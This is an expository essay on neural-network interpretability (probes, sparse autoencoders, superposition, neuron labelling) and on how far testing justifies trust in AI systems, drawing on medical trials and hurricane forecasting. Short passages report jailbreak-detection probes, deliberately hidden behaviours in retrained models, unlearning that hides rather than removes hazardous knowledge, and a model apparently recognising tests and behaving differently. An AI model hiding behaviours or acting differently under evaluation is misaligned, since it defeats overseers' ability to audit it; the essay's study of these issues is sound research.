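One study removed particular kinds of information from BERT, a language model from Google, and measured the effect on its accuracy. In one test, BERT could see the word it had to output and got it right about 94% of the time. Removing information about the twelve broad parts of speech took out 264 of BERT's 768 dimensions and cut its accuracy to about 62%. Removing 264 random directions only cut it to about 90%, so most of the damage came from losing the parts of speech and whatever is correlated with them. A probe could also tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing that information did not lower BERT's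 accuracy, so a probe can evidently succeed on information that the network doesn't need for the task.

Amnesic probing gives much better evidence that a network uses a piece of information than a probe's accuracy does, but it can miss information that no linear probe can read. For example, two units might have the same sign for women and opposite signs for men, with each unit positive half the time. Neither unit alone carries information about gender, and no weighted sum of the two separates the groups, but a later layer could separate them by comparing the signs.

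### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

Training a probe requires labelled examples of a concept, but a sparse autoencoder finds features without them. If those features match the concepts a network uses, a classifier built from a few of them should beat an ordinary probe, at least when labelled examples are scarce or unreliable. Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues tested this in 2025 on 113 datasets, including variations with few examples, wrong labels and test cases unlike the training cases. The classifiers built from autoencoder features won on some datasets. But when the researchers added them to a set of ordinary methods and used validation results to choose among them all, they found no consistent improvement.

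Other comparisons that year had similar results. A team at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful requests, and those using the raw activations were nearly perfect, even on kinds of jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards) that were missing from the training data. Probes limited to about 20 autoencoder features could fit the training data but did noticeably worse on the new jailbreaks. Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues found autoencoders uncompetitive for both detection and steering. Asking for the desired behaviour in the prompt worked better than any steering method they tried.

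Part of the problem is that an autoencoder's copy of the activations leaves things out. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that a language model with one of the best autoencoders of the time inserted into a single layer predicts text only about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, as much compute. It adds that tracing circuits requires inserting autoencoders at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse.

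The features may still be meaningful despite these results. A person who has labels for a concept has information that the autoencoder never received. Some of the failures came from choosing the wrong features. Later in 2025, Dana Arad and colleagues found that steering with autoencoders worked two to three times better when they chose features for their effect on the output. Researchers had usually chosen features by the texts that activated them, and a label based on those texts may be a poor guide to how a feature affects the output.

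Since then, several researchers have gone back to studying a network's own units. Most language models alternate layers of attention heads with layers of units called MLP neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation is as sparse in these neurons as in autoencoder features, and they trace circuits directly through the neurons. If this result holds, researchers can often do without the autoencoder and the errors it makes in copying the network's activations.

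Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked neurons that seemed relevant to harmful text and used them as detectors without further training. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. When used to steer the model, the neurons did about as well as trained methods.

### Superposition and the cat-and-car neuron

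Researchers had turned to autoencoders because individual neurons looked unreadable. In the best-known example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that unrelated concepts can share neurons as long as they rarely occur together.

A neuron that responds to two concepts isn't enough to establish superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines superposition as representing more features than the network's activations have dimensions, with each feature as a direction. Suppose two neurons represent debt as (1, 1) and illness as (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both concepts, so neither has a single meaning. But this isn't superposition, because there are only two concepts in two dimensions. The concepts don't interfere, so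 an analyst could recover each one exactly by adding or subtracting the neurons' activations.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that superposition can arise in training. They trained small networks to reconstruct five inputs after passing them through two units. When the inputs were usually active, the network kept only the two most important. When each input was nearly always zero, it kept all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

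Large networks have much more room for superposition. In a space of d dimensions, only d directions can be exactly at right angles to each other, but far more can be nearly so. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√d, which is 0.016 when d is 4,096. If k other concepts are active at strength 1, the noise when a later layer reads one concept is about √(k/d). At the same d, forty active concepts give noise of 0.1, which is tolerable, but a thousand give 0.49, about half the strength of the concept itself. Superposition is therefore useful only if few of the stored concepts are active at once.

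### Cammarata's case that the evidence was misread

Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, helped find the original evidence for superposition in InceptionV1. In October 2026 he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), citing an article in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape common to cats' faces and car fronts. This explanation needs testing, because it is easy to find something two things have in common after the fact. If it is right, the neuron should respond to a V shape alone but not to a car front without one.

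The other standard example was a circuit that Cammarata found with Chris Olah in 2019. A car feature in one layer seemed to spread across several units in the next layer that otherwise detected dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in the dog units for a later layer to use. Cammarata now writes that nothing in the network uses that combination of units, and that as far as he knows nobody has published a second circuit with that structure.

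Cammarata also trained new versions of the network. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after he changed the architecture to help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same. He then varied the network's size 300-fold. If lack of room causes superposition, the smaller networks should have had neurons that mixed unrelated concepts. He reports that their neurons covered broader concepts instead, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. This is stronger evidence than the new reading of old examples, because it differs from what we would expect under superposition. However, it comes from image networks, and language models have far more to store.

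For language models, he counts each sign of a neuron's activation separately, as a *neuron pole*, because a neuron can do one thing when positive and another when negative. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and the remaining 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

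Models and tools have improved since 2023, but the 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata thinks neurons branch out from one meaning to related ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A sceptic could count those as three jobs, and Cammarata acknowledges that the figure changes with the threshold for weak activations. A chain of small steps can connect almost anything, so the label "one main job" would mean little if the only test were whether people could find a connection. Training records make the claim easier to check, because researchers can see whether the neuron acquired its meanings in the proposed order.

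In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B makes the model more likely to output "John" both for prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. These topics seem unrelated, and the automatic description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron that never does this could still contribute different concepts on different occasions, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Cammarata's.

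The first replies to Cammarata were mixed. According to *Media Monitor*, Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Chris Potts considered it little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the leading models.

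Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because the 90% is the share of neurons that people can label, while Hilton was talking about how a model works. A network with 100,000 neurons has about five billion pairs of neurons, so someone could label nearly every neuron and still know almost nothing about the pairs.

### Testing the labels

A companion paper in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), replaced some of these judgements with measurements on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model is a *mixture of experts*: it sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of its many small subnetworks, called experts. For each token, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

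Loss measures how little probability the model gave to the tokens that came next. If the loss started at 2.00, the rise would take it to about 2.06, and the typical probability of the correct token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. This is a small change for so many deletions, but it isn't negligible, because some loss is unavoidable. If no model could get below 1.70, the avoidable part would have risen by almost a fifth, from 0.30 to 0.36.

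Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. A second model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the non-firing passages were random text. Random text makes the test easy. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, the description "American states" might score almost as well as "Colorado", since few random passages are about any state. To show that the neuron is specific to Colorado, the test would need passages about other states, such as Wyoming.

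A harder test used the descriptions to imitate neurons. Switching off a neuron makes the model's predictions worse. Tigges and colleagues estimated the neuron's activation on each token from its description alone, put the estimates in place of the real values, and undid 73% of the damage that the best possible imitation could undo. If switching off a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible imitation could undo 0.008 of that, the estimates would undo about 0.006. The result covers only high activations, where descriptions work best. Still, it shows that many of the labels contain real information about when and how strongly a neuron fires, which their plausibility alone could not show.

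The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. That is a successful prediction about new cases, but it concerns a single neuron's activity rather than the model's behavior.

Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare role involving tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings, a more moderate position than the title of Cammarata's essay suggests.

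### From one model to 23

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the deletion test to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The test kept the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and found how many neurons each model needed for a typical token. In all four families of ordinary, or dense, models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed rose about twentyfold.

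| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

If all 286,000 neurons had perfect labels, a person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 20 working weeks to read the labels for one token. Software could read them, but someone would still have to turn the result into an explanation that people can follow.

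The comparison slightly disadvantages large models because their losses are lower to begin with, so a 2.9% rise is smaller in absolute terms. Keeping almost all of a model's general ability also takes many more neurons than explaining a particular behaviour, for which a small circuit may be enough. The test doesn't show whether the neurons have readable meanings, and inneratom-ai plans a separate study of the 90% claim.

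The figure of 92.2% needs qualifying because the model that Tigges and colleagues studied also has a shared expert that processes every token, and they kept all of its neurons. Counting those, inneratom-ai calculates that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. If the shared expert's neurons can be removed on the same terms as the others, the model needs 12% to stay within the same loss.

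A mixture of experts can also make neurons look more specialised than they are. If a model sends mostly numbers to one expert, that expert's neurons will appear to respond mostly to numbers. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the model's own sorting, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Nobody has yet run this check on the Qwen model.

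### How the parts interact

Neurons in different layers affect one another through the *residual stream*, a list of numbers that every layer takes as input and adds to. In Llama-3.1-8B the list has 4,096 entries, and the model has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or about 459,000 in all. That is 112 neurons for every entry, and each neuron adds its own direction to the stream.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a well-trained model near its full capacity, but not in the MLP neurons. She argues that the need for compression is much greater in the stream, and that superposition in both places would create too much interference. She doubts that correcting the resulting errors would be worthwhile. She also cites a method for splitting a network's weights into separate components, which found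 fewer working components in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

Her view fits the results of autumn 2026 well, and it would make both sides partly right. Neurons could have clear meanings while the connections between them remained hard to read. In an invented example with a two-dimensional stream, a neuron for Colorado writes (1, 0), and a later neuron for cancer drugs reads in the direction (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives a connection of 0.6, which looks important. But the connection exists only because the stream is too small to keep the two directions apart, and it does no harm if the two concepts never come up together.

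In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson call such connections *interference weights*. They had earlier found that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens, because the two features were never active together. To study the problem in detail, they trained a single-layer language model and measured how much each connection affected the model's output and whether it helped. If researchers could reliably identify the interference weights, they could delete them and read the connections that remained. At present, even perfect labels for every part would not make a network readable like a computer program.

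Circuit tracing avoids some of this by looking only at connections that are active on a particular input. Tigges and colleagues used it to separate a neuron's roles by tracing which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output. Shone and Dunlap studied facts by intervening on neurons. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get one fact wrong, but those neurons mostly represented related concepts. These findings show how parts work together, but each covers a few neurons or facts, so they don't contradict Hilton's estimate.

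### Predicting what the network will do

A direction in a network's activations can seem to mean "negative sentiment", yet adding more of it may not make the output more negative. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) used an optimisation method to find a single direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, depending on how much of it he added. He also found two directions that each steered towards a different task but, when added together, steered towards a third, unrelated one.

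One objection is that Hewitt searched for these directions, and a model may never use them in ordinary operation. He replies that averages of activations and autoencoder features are no more natural, and that directions found by optimisation steer the model better. His experiments show that a label that is correct at one strength may be wrong at another, so a bank that tested the effect of a small change along its probe's direction would need a separate test for a large one. They don't show that most directions behave this way, and he accepts that some may have one consistent meaning.

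Descriptions of a network's activations have so far been a weak basis for predicting its behaviour, as Karvonen and colleagues found when they tested changes to prompts. The 73% that Tigges and colleagues recovered also came from reproducing a model's existing computation one neuron at a time. Small errors in the descriptions of thousands of neurons could add up, or partly cancel, on unfamiliar inputs.

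The most useful results so far come from investigating specific suspicions about a model. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of retrained models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had deliberately hidden in the retrained models. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Such models do badly on questions about the subject, so the training appears to have worked. Judging by the neurons, however, most of the methods seemed to have hidden the knowledge without removing it, so the right prompt or a little more training might bring it back. An auditor can check this by trying to recover the knowledge, which she might not have thought to do if she had seen only the model's wrong answers.

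## How far testing alone can justify trust

The models that seemed to have lost hazardous cybersecurity knowledge had passed a test consisting only of questions. Someone who thinks tested performance is enough could reply that the auditor needed a better test, not an inspection of the network's internals. Whether that reply works depends on what each kind of test can rule out.

### From stored records to everyday use

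Medical researchers have thought more than most about how far testing can justify trust, because they want to try new systems without putting patients at risk. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* sets out a sequence of tests that begins with stored records and ends with monitoring after a hospital adopts the system. The main steps also apply outside medicine.

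| Test | What a good result rules out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back cases from the same source | The model has merely memorised its training cases | It relies on a quirk of that source |
| Cases from another site or a later period | It works only on the original source | Live data may be messier than stored records |
| Silent running on current cases | It can't cope with live data | People may respond badly to its outputs |
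| Randomized trial | Using it makes the measured outcomes much worse than current practice | It may cause rare harms, or fail elsewhere or later |
| Monitoring in use | A large decline has gone unnoticed | People may suffer harm before anyone reacts |

If a bank holds back some of its past loans at random to test a model, those loans come from the same branches and years as the training loans. Later loans are a harder test. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), a benchmark for weather models, similarly tests each model on storms from the years after its training period.

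In silent running, also called shadow mode, a model runs on current cases but nobody acts on its predictions. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a system that first ran this way, with its outputs hidden from radiologists. Silent running can expose problems that are not apparent from stored records. For example, a test result that is in the archive today may not have been available when the doctor had to decide. But *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that silent running can't directly establish whether a system saves pathologists time, since they never see its output. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* quotes the leader of a project on silent trials, who wants them made mandatory. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, there is no standard way to run one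 yet.

A bank could run a credit model silently alongside its loan officers, but it wouldn't learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. To find out, it would have to lend to some of them anyway.

A randomized trial measures what happens when people act on a model's output, which is the test London's comparison with drugs called for. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) gives an example of why such trials matter. In one trial, doctors worked through written cases with or without access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although GPT-4 by itself scored 92%.

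People may change their habits after a trial ends. Sánchez also describes a study of doctors who had begun to use AI routinely in colonoscopies. They found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they later did without it. The study only compared two periods, so something else may have caused the fall, but a short trial could not have detected such an effect.

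Monitoring can make a model seem less accurate than it is. If a hospital successfully treats every patient the model flags, few of them will fall seriously ill, and the model's correct warnings will look like false alarms.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each case, and the cases are independent. The probability that n tests all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

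(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 failures in a million decisions. Getting the limit down to one in a million would take three million clean tests. A single failure in 3,000 tests raises the limit to about 1 in 630.

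The calculation is valid only if the tests are independent. X-rays from one hospital are not, because they share the same scanners and staff habits, so someone who worries that a model fails at certain hospitals should count each hospital as one test, however many images it supplies. A model that works at 30 randomly chosen hospitals could still fail at up to about 10% of all hospitals, and a model tested successfully at only one could still fail at up to 95%. A good result at a second site is therefore reassuring about that site but gives little information about how the model would perform at a third.

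The tests must also resemble use. No number of clean tests on adults limits the failure rate for children.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial is among the best evidence that people can rely on an opaque system without an explanation of how it works. Researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read each mammogram with the highest score, 10, and one read each of the others. This reduced the reading work by 44%.

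Earlier reports showed that screening with AI found more cancers. The remaining worry was that it might miss dangerous ones, which would appear later as interval cancers, those diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson reported the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

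| | With AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Women screened with AI support had 82 interval cancers, and those screened without it had 93. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept AI support if they could rule out a rise of more than 20%, and the top of the interval, an 18% rise, is just under that limit. The result doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, since the interval includes no change and a moderate increase.

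The higher sensitivity should also be interpreted cautiously. Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers, or one fewer for every seven extra cancers found. Some of the other extra cancers might have been found at a later screening, and some might have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm. As Sánchez notes, the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

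Even so, the trial supports the use of this system much better than an accuracy score could. It tested radiologists and software together, so its result includes the effect of any good advice the radiologists ignored or bad advice they followed. Interpreting that result did not require knowing how the network scored mammograms.

However, the result applies to a particular version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared version 1.7, which the trial used, with version 2.1 on mammograms from Norway. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one. It was no better on interval cancers, 44.5% of which got the top score, compared with 45.0% for the older version. The new version looks like an improvement, but those figures come from stored records, so a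 hospital that installs it is partly relying on a lower step of the sequence. Repeating a trial of 106,000 women for every update would be impractical.

### The 2026 hurricane season

Hurricane forecasts are unusually easy to test because forecasters find out within days where a storm went, and the forecast can't change its path. A bank learns much less about whether the loan applicants it rejects would have repaid.

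The US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's position and wind speed every six hours, for up to five days ahead. After the season it compares the forecasts with the best reconstruction of what the storm did. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, define the skill of a forecast as

100 × (e_b − e_f) / e_b,

where e_f is the forecast's error and e_b is the error of a simple baseline. For position, the baseline uses only the behaviour of past storms and the current storm's motion, with no information about the surrounding atmosphere. If it misses by 200 miles and the forecast by 60, the skill is 70%. The comparison partly corrects for seasons in which the storms were easy to predict.

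In 2025, the first year the center used AI models, the average of Google DeepMind's forecasts predicted Atlantic storms' positions 12 to 72 hours ahead slightly better than the center's official forecast. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, found a larger lead in 2026. Up to September 6, the model's five-day position forecasts across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were as much as 30% better than the official ones, though its wind speed forecasts were only about as good.

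Hurricane Isaias was a harder test in October. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models at first predicted a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Isaias came ashore there, at Destin. According to *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026), DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days ahead. The landfall times predicted by the main physics-based systems were a day or more late. In preliminary figures for the season up to mid-October, the model's position forecasts were still more accurate than the official ones.

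The developers can't fully explain this success. Meteorologists had thought that accurate forecasts of a storm's strength required very fine detail, but the model makes them from data on a grid of 28-kilometre squares. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes how it does so as an open research question. Forecasters can know that the model has predicted recent storms well without knowing how it works.

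The number of forecasts overstates the evidence, because successive forecasts of the same storm are far from independent. In 2025 the center issued 240 official Atlantic forecasts for only 13 storms. For 2026, NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) reports ten named storms and one hurricane in the Atlantic, and *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026) reports 20 named storms in the eastern Pacific. The official scores also count a forecast only if the storm existed both when the center issued the forecast and at the time the forecast was for, so they don't penalise a model for predicting that a storm will survive when it dies out.

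The record also doesn't extend to other AI models, or even to every output of the same kind of model. A European AI model predicted storm paths well in 2025, but Lowry reports that it was worse than the baseline at predicting storm strength. Testing revealed this fault, and because the model consistently made storms too weak, the developers could correct for it. They introduced a correction in August 2026 that cut the error to a third of its original size when they applied it to the 2025 storms.

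Even a good model can change its forecast sharply from one run to the next. Dan Brown, who heads the center's operations, told AFP that specialists use their experience to decide which models best capture a particular storm and how to combine them (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). They also look at live data from aircraft and satellites. The center relies heavily on the model but has kept several ways to notice when it goes wrong.

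### Checking the output itself

We can trust some outputs without a track record because we can check them directly. If a computer factors 8,051 into 83 × 97, anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying the two numbers, without knowing how the computer found them.

Proof checkers extend this to mathematics. Someone writes a proof in a formal language, such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. The part of the program that makes the final check is small enough for experts to examine closely. It rejects an invalid step whether a mathematician or an opaque AI system wrote it. The rule of three doesn't apply, because a proof about all whole numbers covers every one of them, not just a sample.

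But a proof checker can't verify that the formal statement means what people intended. Suppose a programmer asks an AI system for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies that requirement. The programmer also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Someone still has to read and understand the statement, although not the proof or the system that produced it.

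Few important decisions have outputs that can be checked against a formal condition. A bank, for example, can't write down a condition that separates borrowers who will repay from those who won't.

### Faults that ordinary tests missed

In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the X-rays from one system and about 1% of those from another. A program that only identified the hospital would have scored an AUC of 0.86 on the combined images, and a network could identify the hospital more than 99.9% of the time. A pneumonia network trained on both sets scored 0.93 on held-back images from the same two sources but 0.82 on images from a third.

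This is an example of *shortcut learning*, in which a model relies on something that predicts the answer in its data but has nothing to do with the task. Testing at the third site showed that something was wrong. Heat maps of the images then suggested part of the cause. They highlighted the metal markers that technicians use to label the patient's left or right side, and these markers differed between hospitals.

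Testing a model on another hospital's data won't always expose a shortcut. In 2021, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee studied neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They found, from feature attributions and generated images, that the networks used text markers and patients' positioning. The networks did worse at new hospitals, but the researchers warned that some shortcuts may work there too, so a model could pass an external test by using them. In the pneumonia study, doctors found the asthma rule by reading a model. That rule would probably also have held up in records from other hospitals that sent asthmatics to intensive care.

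A widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, failed for a different reason. Epic, which supplies hospitals' record systems, had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83 for it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the threshold they examined, it raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only 12% of the alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

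Hundreds of hospitals were already using Epic's sepsis model when wider testing exposed its weakness. The model was a form of logistic regression, so it was a black box mainly because Epic kept the formula secret. A later study at Michigan by Fahad Kamran and colleagues helped to explain the weakness. When they counted only predictions made before doctors had begun to suspect sepsis, the model did about as well as guessing. Much of its apparent accuracy had come from records of what doctors were already doing. Someone who could read the formula might have noticed this sooner, since STAT reported that its inputs included orders for antibiotics, but reading it wouldn't have shown how many patients the model missed.

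Shortcuts and misleading inputs can affect every model trained on the same data, but other failures can vary between models that score almost equally on a test. In a 2020 study, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google trained 50 copies of an image network that differed only in random choices made during training. The standard deviation of their accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images, but more than 2 points on pixelated ones. Networks that detected eye disease also performed differently from one another when the photographs came from a type of camera absent from the training data.

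D'Amour and colleagues call this *underspecification*, because the training data and the ordinary test don't determine which of many models a developer will get. The tied models all belong to a Rashomon set. A company that retrains its model and sees the same test score may therefore have a model that behaves differently in use. Wider testing revealed the problem here, but only because the researchers thought to pixelate the images and change the camera. Inspecting a model can help testers decide what to vary, but they still have to run the test.

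### Changing conditions and recognised tests

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the Epic sepsis alerts. COVID-19 had changed the mix of patients and the likely cause of a fever, and the model was producing too many false alerts. Tests on patients from before the pandemic could not have measured how well the model would perform on patients with COVID-19.

An explanation could have given the staff an earlier warning. If they had known how much fever raised the score, they could have predicted that an epidemic of viral fever would set off false alarms. In general, an explanation helps when conditions change if it identifies a relationship the model depends on and people have some reason to think that relationship will or won't last. A list of the most important inputs is usually too vague for this.

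Hurricane forecasters can't yet make such a prediction about DeepMind's model. Michigan Public (2025) quotes James Franklin, a former branch chief at the hurricane center, who says that models of this kind find patterns in past storms that a person could not extract. If warming seas produce storms unlike any in the records, those patterns may or may not hold. Physics-based models also make errors, as Isaias showed, but meteorologists know which equations they solve and can expect those equations to stay true. The center therefore has a reason to keep running physics-based models even in years when they do worse.

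General-purpose models are harder to judge by testing, because they may recognise a test, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected of Claude Opus 4.6, and behave differently in it. If a model recognised 2,700 of 3,000 clean tests, at most 300 would be evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the rule of three would put the limit on its failure rate at 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't solve this. Studying the model's internals could help auditors identify which tests it recognised, so that they could discard those tests or make them more realistic.

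## Whether explanations help the people who use or face a decision

Even a lending model with excellent test results is wrong about some applicants. A loan officer has to decide in each case whether to follow the model's output. If the model marks an applicant down by mistake, the applicant needs to find the mistake and show it to the bank. Many researchers and lawmakers expect explanations to help both the officer and the applicant.

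### Why more trust isn't a gain in itself

*Appropriate reliance* means following a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability p. A user follows a share r of its right answers and a share w of its wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one, so the user's accuracy is

p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − w).

If the system is right 80% of the time, and the user follows 70% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, she is right 70% of the time. If merely persuasive explanations raise both shares by ten points, her accuracy rises to 76%, although she is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. She would be right 80% of the time if she always agreed with the system. To beat the system, she has to be selective. For example, she would be right 84% of the time if she followed 95% of its right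 answers and 60% of its wrong ones.

A study can find that explanations improve accuracy without showing that they improve anyone's judgement. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is an extreme case because it tested only cases in which the advice was correct. When the advice is always correct, anything that makes people agree with it more often will make them more accurate. The paper acknowledges that wrong advice could have different effects.

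Earlier studies had a milder form of this problem. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed experiments in which people did better with an AI system that explained itself than they did alone. These are some of the results:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting deceptive reviews (accuracy) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
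| Predicting income category (accuracy) | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging nutrition (accuracy) | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Predicting low blood oxygen (AUC) | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

In every case, the AI would have done better alone. Such results can't show whether the explanations helped anyone notice an error, since people could have improved this much just by agreeing with the AI more often.

### Right and wrong advice

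Bansal and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which the AI was about as accurate as the people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI judged 84% of the reviews correctly and answered 65% of the logic questions correctly. Participants who judged reviews earned a bonus for getting more than 90% right, so they couldn't earn it by copying the AI.

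Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was usually a set of words that LIME had identified as important. For logic questions, it was a short written argument for the recommended answer.

People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not measurably improve their results further. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either.

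On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects can offset each other in the average. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a loss of about five percentage points on the other eight would cancel a gain of one point on those 42. A bank would care about more than average accuracy, because a loan officer is there mainly to catch the model's mistakes.

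For book reviews, however, explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot these errors unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that people learned to rely on the AI less after seeing it make obvious mistakes.

The researchers also tried presenting the case for the AI's second choice when its confidence was low. This made people less likely to agree with doubtful recommendations, but it didn't significantly improve their final answers. Someone who doubts a recommendation still has to find the right answer. Replacing LIME's highlights with ones chosen by a person didn't significantly help either.

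Participants still liked these explanations. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the hand-picked highlights for doubtful cases rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. A bank that asked its loan officers whether explanations were useful could easily get a favourable answer even if the explanations did not improve their decisions.

### When people can see the formula

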